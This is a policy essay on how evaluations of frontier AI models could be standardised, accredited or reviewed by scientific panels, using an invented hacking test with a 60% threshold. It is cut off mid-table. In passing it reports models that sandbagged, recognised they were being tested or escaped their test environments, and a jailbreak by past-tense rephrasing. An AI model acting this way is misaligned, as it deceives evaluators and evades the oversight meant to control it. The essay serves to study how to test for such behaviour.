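NIST is a government agency and can publish guidance without a consensus of national bodies, but it consults widely and its guidance can influence formal standards. Its unit CAISI drafted AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices meant to support valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

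The consultation drew comments from outside the industry. Civil rights groups commented in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Researchers presented their findings on the reliability of AI agents in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

AI 800-3 deals with the part of evaluation that is easiest to settle by calculation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalised linear mixed models, which can separate a model's ability from the difficulty of individual tasks. In a simple version, if *p* is the chance that a model solves a task, then

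log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. An analyst estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full table of results. The technique can also help expose faulty tasks, such as one that strong models fail and weak models pass.

The researchers applied this approach to 22 frontier models on three general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. NIST reports that in many cases it measured the uncertainty in scores more precisely than current techniques. It would help estimate how much luck affects scores on the invented hacking test, but a statistical model cannot determine which tools real attackers have.

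NIST's newer work is also moving away from a single prescribed test. A draft framework of August 2026 gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Another new programme does use common tests, with data that developers cannot see in advance, but it starts with image analysis (Bordoloi, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, 2026).

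Government institutes have also been cautious. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of such institutes, leaves several difficult subjects out of its best-practice document, including how to build an evaluation, interpret the results and do red teaming. For the particular problems of testing agents, it refers readers to other documents, including AI 800-2.

Standardising the process first makes sense for two reasons. A rule about recording prompts will probably outlast any set of hacking tasks, and experts who disagree about a pass mark can still agree on how to report a score. However, Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, acknowledged in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that focusing on process tends to make it harder to enforce an outcome.

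### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects that industry dominates JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the members' affiliations, so the group searched online, especially on LinkedIn, for people who said they were involved. It found 143:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
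| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on it. Euronews (2025) reports that the group also found that corporate interests accounted for 56% of the experts on the national body's AI committee in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands.

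The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

Neither figure is a reliable count. Consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, so the first may exaggerate industry's share. The questionnaire may understate it, since some "independent" experts could have corporate clients. Its results are also on a platform that the public cannot read. The Commission acknowledged in earlier answers to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority. Industry probably supplies about half the experts or somewhat more.

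A multinational can also gain influence by joining the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about seeing people from seven countries support similar positions, then realising they all had the same line manager. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard-setting for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often starts with an empty page, so companies that already have an internal policy can shape the draft from the start. This is a particular worry for frontier evaluations because the leading developers already have their own detailed protocols.

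However, companies within "industry" have different interests. DEKRA, one of the companies on JTC 21, sells testing and inspection services and might welcome demanding tests. Companies that buy AI systems also have reasons to want accurate measurement. The count would be more informative if it separated the companies that a standard would constrain from those that would rely on its results.

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that developers have knowledge the committees need. JTC 21 would have to exclude AI providers if it adopted the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The argument about knowledge is a serious one for frontier models, because few people outside the developers and government institutes have much experience of drawing out a model's full capabilities.

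The EU also funds some other participants. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the trade union confederation receives €366,000. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk management and conformity assessment.

Public comments and national votes give some protection against a one-sided draft. But commenters usually see the text after the drafters have chosen the basic approach, and the national committees seem to have a similar share of corporate members. Pressure to finish can narrow participation further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its active experts complete six delayed drafts.

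### Private committees and public law

Even a perfectly balanced committee would have no mandate from voters. Corporate Europe Observatory points to the AI Act's requirement that the remaining risks of a high-risk system be "acceptable", and argues that legislators and judges should decide how much risk or bias is acceptable. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation questions whether a technical standard can express human rights at all.

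In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. The court also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting and check the final text. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

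The second ruling concerned finished standards. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

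The European Ombudsman found no maladministration when it closed Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint in November 2026. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the standards undergo meaningful review before the Commission approves them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

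The Commission's approval gives a harmonised standard some democratic backing, since the Commission answers to the European Parliament. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. A value judgement in a technical clause could therefore pass unnoticed.

Legislators can reduce the problem for evaluation methods by setting the threshold themselves and leaving the committee to decide only how to measure the score. But technical rules, such as how to treat refusals, also favour one kind of mistake over another, so legislators should at least say which kind they would rather risk.

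### The invented cyber test as a standard

Suppose the legislature keeps the 60% threshold in the law and asks a standards body to write the hacking test. The working group has to agree on which tools the model can use. The model scored 52% with the basic set and 68% with the debugger and network scanner. A developer's expert might argue for the basic set because most users have nothing better. An expert from a cyber-defence agency would want the debugger and network scanner.

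If neither gives way, they might agree on a phrase such as "tools appropriate to the threat". Both evaluators would then comply with the standard but still disagree about whether the model requires safeguards. The committee would have reached consensus without answering the legislature's question.

A trial between laboratories could expose this before publication. Ten laboratories might test the same model on the same tasks under the draft wording and report scores from 50% to 70%. If a fixed list of tools narrowed the range to 66–70%, the committee would have strong evidence for including the list, but it would still need evidence from outside the trial that real attackers use those tools.

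Since the hacking tasks have to stay secret, the committee could set rules for their difficulty and variety, and leave a public institute to write and guard the tasks. Laboratories would then need the institute's cooperation to apply the standard.

If the law were European and the Commission cited the standard, developers that followed it would be presumed to conform with the law even where the standard was wrong. Suppose the committee had chosen the basic tools. A developer that followed the standard would get a score of 52% and not have to add safeguards, and the Commission would find it hard to fault that developer for using an inadequate test. To change the result for later models, the Commission would probably have to get the standard revised, or restrict or withdraw the reference to it.

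## The case for accrediting evaluation laboratories

A written method still needs someone competent to run it, and accreditation is the usual way to check competence. An authoritative body examines a laboratory and, if satisfied, formally recognises it as competent and impartial for specified types of work. Regulators already rely on accredited laboratories to test drinking water, toys and building materials.

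Accreditation has one big advantage over standards committees, which is that a laboratory can get it for a method it developed itself. The laboratory has to show that the method works for its intended purpose, but it doesn't have to persuade dozens of national bodies to adopt it. A regulator could therefore use AI tests that outside experts had examined, without waiting for the committees to finish drafting. Australia's accreditor, NATA, sends practising professionals to assess their peers. Its *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that this suits AI because such people understand the systems and their risks, though NATA would also gain business from accrediting AI laboratories.

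### The chain of trust

A laboratory that wants accreditation for the invented hacking test applies to its national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany. The accreditor sends a team that includes at least one expert in that type of test. The team reads the laboratory's procedures, interviews its staff, checks old records and watches a test in progress. After the laboratory corrects any faults the team finds, the accreditor publishes the list of tests the accreditation covers.

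The accreditor must itself follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which requires it to be impartial, use competent assessors and not offer the testing services it accredits. It must also assess part of each laboratory's work at least every two years and repeat the full assessment within five.

| Who is assessed | Who does the assessing | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| The testing laboratory | National accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17025 |
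| The national accreditation body | Teams from other accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 |

Accreditors that pass this peer evaluation can sign an agreement to treat one another's accredited results as equally reliable. *國際認證的(多邊)相互承認協議*, a summary from Taiwan's standards bureau (BSMI), reports that 118 accreditation bodies covering 119 economies took part in the laboratory agreement. The agreements are voluntary, but regulators can rely on them where the law requires a test. ILAC, the organisation behind the laboratory agreement, has since merged with its counterpart for certification bodies to form Global ACI.

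If AI evaluation laboratories joined this system, a regulator in Seoul could accept the results of a hacking test from a laboratory in Berlin without inspecting the laboratory. It would rely on the German accreditor and on the foreign accreditors who had evaluated that accreditor.

### What ISO/IEC 17025 would require of an AI laboratory

ISO/IEC 17025 applies to any kind of testing, so it doesn't mention language models. Some of its requirements would carry over easily to AI evaluation, but others rely on things the field doesn't yet have.

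To meet the standard's impartiality requirement, a laboratory must identify anything that could bias its results and show how it removes or limits the risk. An AI laboratory could disclose its investments, any free computing credits from developers and the former employers of its staff, and it could fix its fee before the test. Developers would usually pay the fee, which the standard permits. AI has no agreed rule on which ties to a developer are too close.

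The laboratory must also define the skills each job needs and check that its staff have them. For tests of a model's hacking ability, a good check would be to give evaluators a model of known ability and see how much of that ability they can draw out. There is no agreed qualification for this work. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that it is unclear what combination of skills AI assessors need, and that their employers mostly train them in-house.

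Customers can see from an accreditation's scope exactly what the laboratory can do. A materials laboratory might list a tensile test on steel under a numbered standard. An AI laboratory would need an equally precise entry, such as "success rate of text-based agents on network intrusion tasks lasting up to eight hours, with these tools". "AI safety testing" would be too broad. Accreditors can also grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods within set limits without reapplying. AI laboratories would need this because their tasks go out of date quickly.

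The rules on choosing a method come closest to the question of certifying one. A laboratory that uses a standard method as written must verify that it can run the method properly. If it invents a method, changes a standard one or uses one outside its intended scope, it must validate that method as far as the application requires. Most tests of frontier models would need validation. To validate the hacking test, a laboratory could try it on models of known ability, vary the prompts and tools to see how much the score changes, and compare the results with those of human hackers on the same tasks. It would struggle to show that the score predicts success in real attacks, since nobody can stage a serious one.

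#### Measurement uncertainty

The standard requires laboratories to take account of every significant source of uncertainty. The interval of 42% to 62% around the invented model's score of 52% covers only the luck involved in a test of 100 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. Suppose that choices about prompts and software settings, which differ from one competent laboratory to another, add a further standard deviation of 6 points. If the two sources are independent, the combined figure is

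√(5² + 6²) ≈ 7.8 points

and the 95% interval widens to roughly 37% to 67%. Few AI laboratories could fill in the second number, because it takes repeated trials in several laboratories to estimate it.

A laboratory that reports a pass or fail must also document its "decision rule", meaning how it took uncertainty into account. In the invented case, this would make the choice between caution and proof visible. But the standard doesn't prescribe a rule. The law or the method can set one, and if neither does, the laboratory agrees one with the customer, who in this case would be the developer.

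#### Traceability and reference models

A kitchen scale gives the right weight because someone calibrated it against a known mass, which someone else had calibrated against a more accurate one, and so on up to a national standard. Metrologists call this traceability. Hacking ability has no standard unit, so tests of it cannot be traced in this way. Where ordinary traceability is impossible, ISO/IEC 17025 allows laboratories to use suitable reference materials or agreed reference methods. Kuch and Kirmes suggest that AI laboratories may need synthetic datasets for this purpose.

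For a capability test, the natural reference would be a model with known properties. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built something close to this in 2024 by training "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The experimenters know what such a model can do, so they can measure how much of that ability an evaluator recovers without the password. An institute could freeze a model like this, keep its weights secure and lend it to laboratories. It would be an imperfect reference, since a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one nobody has noticed, and it would need replacing as models improved.

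#### Proficiency testing

A proficiency test works like the trials that standards committees run between laboratories, except that it checks the laboratories and not the method. A common way to score each laboratory is

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the spread the organiser considers reasonable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, while one beyond 3 in either direction calls for action. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to take part in such tests, or in other comparisons between laboratories, where these are available and appropriate.

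The same international recognition system also covers organisations that run proficiency tests and those that produce reference materials. ILAC, for example, has recognised Korea's accreditor in both fields. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalents to proficiency tests have been joint exercises in which government institutes tested the same models and compared their methods. A regular scheme would need a steady supply of models, secret tasks and an accepted value for each score.

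In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory and AISI could help fill these gaps. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that they are responsible for the measurement work in the consortium following up the government's roadmap, through a new AI Centre for Measurement.

### Two accredited laboratories, one wrong answer

Even with all of this in place, accredited laboratories could underestimate what a model can do for attackers. Suppose the law specifies the basic tools for the hacking test. Two accredited laboratories run it with well-trained staff, keep complete records, and report scores of 52% and 53% with honest statements of uncertainty. But real attackers have a debugger and a network scanner, and with those tools the model would score 68%. Both laboratories have met the terms of their accreditation, yet the developer doesn't have to add safeguards.

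Proficiency testing could make matters worse. If no one knows the model's true ability, the organiser may use the participants' average as the accepted value, *X*. If most participants use the basic tools, *X* might be 52% and *σ* 4 percentage points. A laboratory that used the better tools and reported 68% would then get a *z* of 4 and have to explain its result as an error.

A defender of accreditation can reply that assessors do examine the method. A laboratory that designs its own test must validate it for the intended use, and the accreditor's expert must examine that validation. The expert could ask why attackers in the test lack a debugger that real attackers have. A laboratory must also warn a customer when the method they request is unsuitable or outdated.

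This reply shows that accreditation can catch many bad methods, but the laboratory and its customer normally decide the "intended use" between them. If the developer asks what an ordinary user could do with the model, the basic tools may be valid for measuring that. The regulator may then treat the result as an answer to its own question, even though the laboratory correctly answered a different one.

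Approval also applies to one laboratory at a time. A second laboratory could get accreditation for a version with the better tools, because that version is valid for its own stated purpose. The developer could then choose which laboratory to use, and the regulator would still have to decide between two accredited scores, 52% and 68%.

A regulator could prevent much of this by writing the context of use itself and making it a condition of accreditation. For the hacking test, it might require laboratories to use tools that match those of a capable criminal group, and have accreditors check that they do. Accreditors already run such schemes for other regulators. Under these schemes, though, the regulator or its advisers decide what the test has to show, and accreditors check that the laboratories can show it.

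### Why Britain held back

The British roadmap of September 2025 considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, an industry of 524 companies worth about £1 billion in 2024. The first was to certify or register individual professionals. The second was to certify the processes that assessors use, such as bias audits or performance tests, which resembles certifying an evaluation method. The third was to accredit assurance firms.

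The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose to start with professionals. It judged the market too immature for the other two, mainly because there were too few standards to assess anyone against. It also worried that certifying a process could imply a consensus that didn't exist and make it harder for firms to update their services. In cybersecurity, certification under the Common Criteria scheme took an average of six months to a year, and the cost deterred many firms.

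These are sensible worries, but a qualified professional with a bad test will still get a bad result, and the qualification may make it look more credible. The roadmap itself cites a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, and registering the people who use those tools would not fix the metrics.

Britain's accreditor, UKAS, has also moved cautiously. Its *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* describes two bulletins, one issued by UKAS in June 2025 and one written with DAkkS, and stresses that neither adds any requirements. Both cover how laboratories and certifiers use AI in their own work, not how to test an AI system.

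UKAS and DAkkS's joint bulletin is relevant to AI evaluation because many evaluators use one language model to grade another's answers. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* says that an AI system used in an evaluation must be validated like any other technical resource, and that staff need training to avoid trusting it too much. It also says that a person must make the final decision on whether a product conforms. An accredited laboratory could therefore let a model grade thousands of hacking attempts if the laboratory had shown that the grading was sound, but a person would have to decide whether the developer had passed.

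### Certificates for AI management

Much of what companies advertise as accredited AI certification is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, and does not involve laboratories. An accreditor assesses a certification body under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and that body audits the company's policies, responsibilities and risk controls.

Singapore's accreditor opened a programme in February 2025 for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. In November 2025, BSI (2025), the British standards and certification company, announced that it was the first certifier UKAS had accredited for the standard. One certificate holder is Suprema, a Korean maker of fingerprint and face scanners for doors. Lagonsin (2026) explains in *Suprema wins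 AI governance certification for access control* that the standard covers how an organisation governs AI, not how well a product performs. A buyer therefore cannot learn from Suprema's certificate how often its scanners let in the wrong person.

Kuch and Kirmes nevertheless call management certification the only "trust anchor" available for complex models, because science cannot yet reliably predict how such models behave. A well-run company can at least monitor a model, restrict its use and react when something goes wrong. That is a reason to want such certificates, but they don't help a regulator decide whether 52% or 68% is the right score.

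### Laboratories that test AI

Some schemes cover testing. The one closest to the traditional model is in Korea, where the national accreditor, KOLAS, assesses laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025. An institute at Dong-Eui University in Busan has added ISO/IEC TS 4213 to its accredited scope, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*. TS 4213 explains how to measure the performance of classifiers, which sort things into categories, such as X-rays with and without a tumour. Classifiers suit accreditation well because a laboratory can assemble examples with known answers, count the errors and get much the same result as any other laboratory with the same data. Accrediting tests of a hacking agent is much harder, because the agent can choose from thousands of actions and does better with a skilled operator.

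In October 2026, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator (IMDA), accredited its first five firms for testing language models: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the foundation assessed their testing competence, track record, capacity to deliver and finances. IMDA's chief executive said that each firm was recognised only for specific kinds of testing, according to *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (AsiaOne, 2026).

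The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* has some features that would suit a fast-moving field. Accreditation is free, so small firms can apply, and it lasts 12 months, so each renewal can reflect new testing standards. The programme also warns customers that an assessment covers only the agreed risks at the time of the test and excludes later changes to the system.

But the foundation's scheme differs from ordinary laboratory accreditation. The Singapore Accreditation Council runs the national scheme for that, and its rules, in *SAC-SINGLAS 001* (2026), use ISO/IEC 17011 for the accreditor and ISO/IEC 17025 for the laboratory. The foundation's published criteria instead refer to guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing language-model applications. They also require a commitment to doing business in Singapore, which has no bearing on technical skill. And the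 foundation wants to build up the local testing industry and introduce accredited firms to customers, so it has a reason to want many accredited firms.

France's national metrology laboratory, LNE, has its own certificate for the processes companies use to develop AI. It has also built a platform for evaluating AI systems, although the commercial return has been slow to arrive. In October 2026, BSI launched a set of assurance schemes that includes one on the performance of language models (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

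None of these schemes is aimed at dangerous capabilities in frontier models. New standards, including the one on testing generative AI that Singapore proposed in April 2026, may widen what laboratories can offer. For now, though, an accreditor assessing the hypothetical hacking test would have little to compare it with.

### A government check on accredited laboratories

The United States has long relied on both accredited laboratories and a government decision to validate cryptographic products. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information must use modules (hardware or software that encrypts data) that have passed the Cryptographic Module Validation Program. NIST and the Canadian government's cybersecurity centre run the program together.

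A company that wants a certificate hires an accredited laboratory. Another NIST programme accredits the laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025 and extra requirements for cryptographic testing. The laboratory checks the module against a government standard, FIPS 140-3, using published test requirements, and sends its report to the validation programme. Although the laboratory does most of the work, only government reviewers can approve the module. They question the laboratory about anything unclear and issue the certificate only when they are satisfied.

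The government also decides what counts as a proper test. When laboratories interpret a requirement differently, the programme can publish guidance that binds them all. In the invented case, this guidance would settle the dispute about the debugger for every laboratory. A reviewer who saw scores of 52% from one laboratory and 68% from another would have the authority to ask why they differed.

Part of the testing of cryptographic modules is much easier than testing AI would be. To check an encryption algorithm, a NIST server sends the laboratory a set of inputs, and the module has to return the correct outputs, which anyone with a trusted implementation can work out in advance. Nobody knows the correct score for an AI model on a test of its hacking ability, so its result can't be checked this way.

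Even so, the programme has let through a serious fault in an approved method. In 2006, NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed in 2007 that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output and so break the encryption that relied on it. NIST told people to stop using it only in 2013, after press reports that the NSA had planted the weakness. Until then, a laboratory could correctly confirm that a module implemented the algorithm as written, and the government could validate it, so more careful laboratory work would not have helped.

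The programme is also slow. Companies have often waited more than a year for a certificate, and a security patch can leave a module uncertified until the new version is approved. If AI models faced similar waits, many would be replaced before they were certified.

### Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding and insulation added during a refurbishment. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, examined how such products reached the market. Much of the testing had taken place at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that UKAS had accredited.

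The inquiry found that BRE's work on the fire safety of external walls had suffered for years from unprofessional conduct, poor oversight and a lack of scientific rigour. The clearest example involved Celotex, which made most of the insulation on the tower. Its product failed a large-scale fire test in early 2014. For a second test that May, Celotex put fire-resistant boards at critical points in the wall, and the wall passed. BRE's report did not mention the boards. The inquiry concluded that Celotex had set out to mislead the market and that BRE had been complicit.

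The inquiry also found that the assessments by UKAS, the accreditor, lacked rigour, that it did not always follow up the failings it discovered, and that it relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed. An assessor who reads the reports a laboratory chooses to show will probably not find out about boards that the reports leave out.

An AI developer could do something similar by giving the laboratory a version of its model with extra safeguards. An accreditor would be better able to catch this than UKAS was, because an AI evaluation can leave a complete log and another laboratory can rerun it, whereas a fire test destroys the wall being tested. But someone would have to keep the logs, confirm that the test version matched the released one, and make occasional unannounced visits.

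Dishonest testing was part of the trouble, but so was the choice of test. Government guidance allowed builders to choose cladding panels for tall buildings by a rating called Class 0, which depended on small-scale tests of a product's surface. In 2001, BRE ran large-scale tests for the government in which aluminium panels with a plastic core burned violently despite their Class 0 rating. The government kept the results confidential and left Class 0 in its guidance. Panels of the same general type were on Grenfell Tower 16 years later. An honest laboratory could have measured Class 0 precisely, and the rating would still have been a poor guide to how a whole wall would burn.

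The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would develop test methods and also test and certify products. In February 2025, the government agreed to create the regulator but declined to let it test or certify products, saying this would create a conflict of interest.

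## The case for independent scientific panels

Whether Class 0 predicted how the outside of a tall building would burn was a scientific question, but outside scientists could not use the 2001 results to challenge the rating because those results were confidential. An independent panel could prevent this. Its members would have no stake in the product, would examine the evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure, and would publish their conclusion and the reasons for it.

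A panel can also report that no existing method is good enough, which would be hard for a government institute that had built its own test or a laboratory that sold one. Unlike a standards committee, it does not have to win over the companies that its decision would constrain. Because it publishes its reasoning, a developer that disagrees can point to a study it thinks the panel misread. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a method's credibility should depend on empirical evidence of what it can assess, under which conditions and with what limitations, rather than on wide use and professional acceptance alone.

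### Three panels on AI

Three international groups of experts already advise governments on AI. The oldest writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that an independent writing team, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has full discretion over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts but cannot overrule the writers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also comment.

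The second is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members and calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs. Military uses of AI are outside its remit.

The third, the EU AI Act's scientific panel, is the most closely connected to enforcement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its rules, and the European Commission appointed the panel's first 60 members on 1 June 2026.

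| | Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summarise evidence on risks at the frontier of AI | Summarise evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Advise the AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the EU AI Act |
| Appointment | Governments nominate advisers, but the writers are independent | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | The Commission appoints members after an open call |
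| Funding and staff | AISI and Mila, a Quebec research institute, provide the secretariat | Existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions that must be public | The Commission pays for tasks the AI Office requests and provides the secretariat |
| Conflicts of interest | Contributors' affiliations are public | Members must disclose conflicts throughout their term | Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations are public |
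| Output | Reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | A preliminary report and a brief on one incident in 2026 | Opinions, alerts and questions for developers |
| Power to trigger action | None | None | Can send alerts, but the AI Office decides what follows |

The EU panel can issue a "qualified alert" if a simple majority of its members agree. The alert must concern a model that may pose a concrete risk at EU level or meet the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can then demand information, evaluate the model, seek restrictions on it, or close the alert.

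The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. A third of the members must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. In autumn 2026, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

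None of the three has the authority to approve an evaluation method. The EU panel comes closest, because its tasks include helping to develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). In late November 2026, it was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations. Its alerts concern models rather than evaluation methods. If the panel thought a developer's hacking test was unsound, it could advise the AI Office to reject the test, but it could issue an alert only if it also had reason to worry about the model.

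### What the Safety Report concludes about evaluations

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be after release. They give three main reasons for this gap.

Many benchmarks don't measure the capability they are meant to. A model can often answer multiple-choice questions by using shortcuts, which inflates its score. In some experiments, models have also scored lower than they could have, which is known as sandbagging.

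Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. In one study the report cites, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

Testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. For example, some models refused a harmful request but answered it when the user rephrased it in the past tense.

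Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. A red team's failure to find a problem also does not mean that the risk is low, especially if the team had little time or access. Companies and governments still rely partly on evaluations for major decisions about releasing models.

These findings are a good reason to distrust an unvalidated test, but a regulator can't use them to decide what to do with a particular score. Shortcuts raise scores and sandbagging lowers them, so a model's 52% on the invented hacking test could be too high or too low. Someone would have to study that test to find out which.

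### How PCAST judged forensic methods

American forensic science shows what happens when a panel does rule on particular methods. In September 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), outside experts who advised the White House, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The report examined methods for deciding whether a trace from a crime, such as a fingerprint or a bite mark, came from a particular person or object. Courts had accepted most of these methods for decades.

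PCAST's main test was "foundational validity". A method passes if empirical studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate suitable for the intended use. Whether an examiner applied the method properly in a particular case is a separate question, which PCAST called "validity as applied". It insisted that experience, accreditation and professional standards could not replace evidence of foundational validity.

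PCAST wanted "black-box" studies of the many forensic methods that depend on an examiner's judgement. In these studies, researchers give many examiners samples whose true source is known and count the mistakes. PCAST asked for more than one study of each method, by separate groups, and for people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee the studies.

| Method | PCAST's conclusion |
|---|---|
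| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Valid |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Older, subjective approach not valid; newer software valid only within narrow limits |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but with a substantial rate of false matches |
| Marks on bullets and cartridge cases | Not yet established, with only one suitable study |
| Matching a footprint to a particular shoe | Not established, with no suitable studies |
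| Bite marks | Not valid, and unlikely to become so |

For fingerprints, PCAST relied on two black-box studies. In one, excluding comparisons they called inconclusive, examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 comparisons of prints from different people. That is a rate of 1 in 604, but chance can easily affect a count as small as six, so PCAST also gave an upper limit of 1 in 306. In the other study, the upper limit was 1 in 18. PCAST approved the method but wanted juries to hear these figures.

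The one suitable firearms study shows how much an error rate can depend on the scoring rule. Examiners compared 2,178 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly ruled out a match in 1,421 pairs, wrongly declared one in 22, and called 735 inconclusive. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers and got an error rate of 1.5% (22 out of 1,443). Counting them as correct would have given 1.0%, and counting them as errors would have given 35%. Researchers still disagree about how to treat inconclusive answers, much as AI evaluators disagree about refusals.

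### The response, and NIST's later reviews

Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on which evidence courts should admit. The FBI objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria and overlooked relevant studies. The National District Attorneys Association, which represents prosecutors, accused PCAST of bias and of ignoring research by specialists. Judges were divided over the recommendations.

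In response to the complaint about missing studies, PCAST invited its critics to send any it had overlooked, and in January 2017 it published an addendum that left its main conclusions in place. The complaint about the criteria was harder to settle. In 2021, the Justice Department argued that black-box studies are not the only way to establish validity. That position is scientifically reasonable, but it leaves open what else could show how often examiners make mistakes.

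The report also gave researchers a clear target. A later firearms study involving the FBI tested 173 examiners and found false-match rates below 1%, although the dispute over inconclusive answers also applies to this study.

PCAST recommended that NIST keep assessing forensic methods, partly because NIST has no stake in prosecutions. NIST then carried out "scientific foundation reviews", which examine the published evidence for a method and its limits. Its 2023 review of bite marks found no good evidence that people's front teeth leave unique patterns, that skin records those patterns reliably, or that examiners can interpret them accurately. By contrast, a 2022 review found that methods for examining digital evidence had a solid basis in computer science.

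NIST's review of complex DNA mixtures is the most relevant to AI. Forensic laboratories had done many validation studies but had not published enough of the data for outsiders to judge how reliable their methods were. A panel reviewing AI developers' private tests would probably have the same problem.

### The invented cyber test before a panel

Suppose the law requires a panel to review the hacking test before a regulator can use it. The panel would start by stating the exact claim, that a score of 60% or more identifies models that would give attackers serious help. It would then summarise any published evidence for that claim and list the gaps in it.

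To fill the main gap, the panel could commission a black-box study. Professional hackers would spend several weeks attacking replicas of company networks with the help of ten different models. Suppose five of the models make a big difference and five do not. Twelve evaluation teams, who don't know which models are which, then run the test on all ten, first with the basic tools and then with the better ones. For each set of tools, this gives 60 verdicts on dangerous models and 60 on safe ones:

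| Tools in the test | Dangerous models that score below 60% | Safe models that score 60% or more |
|---|---|---|
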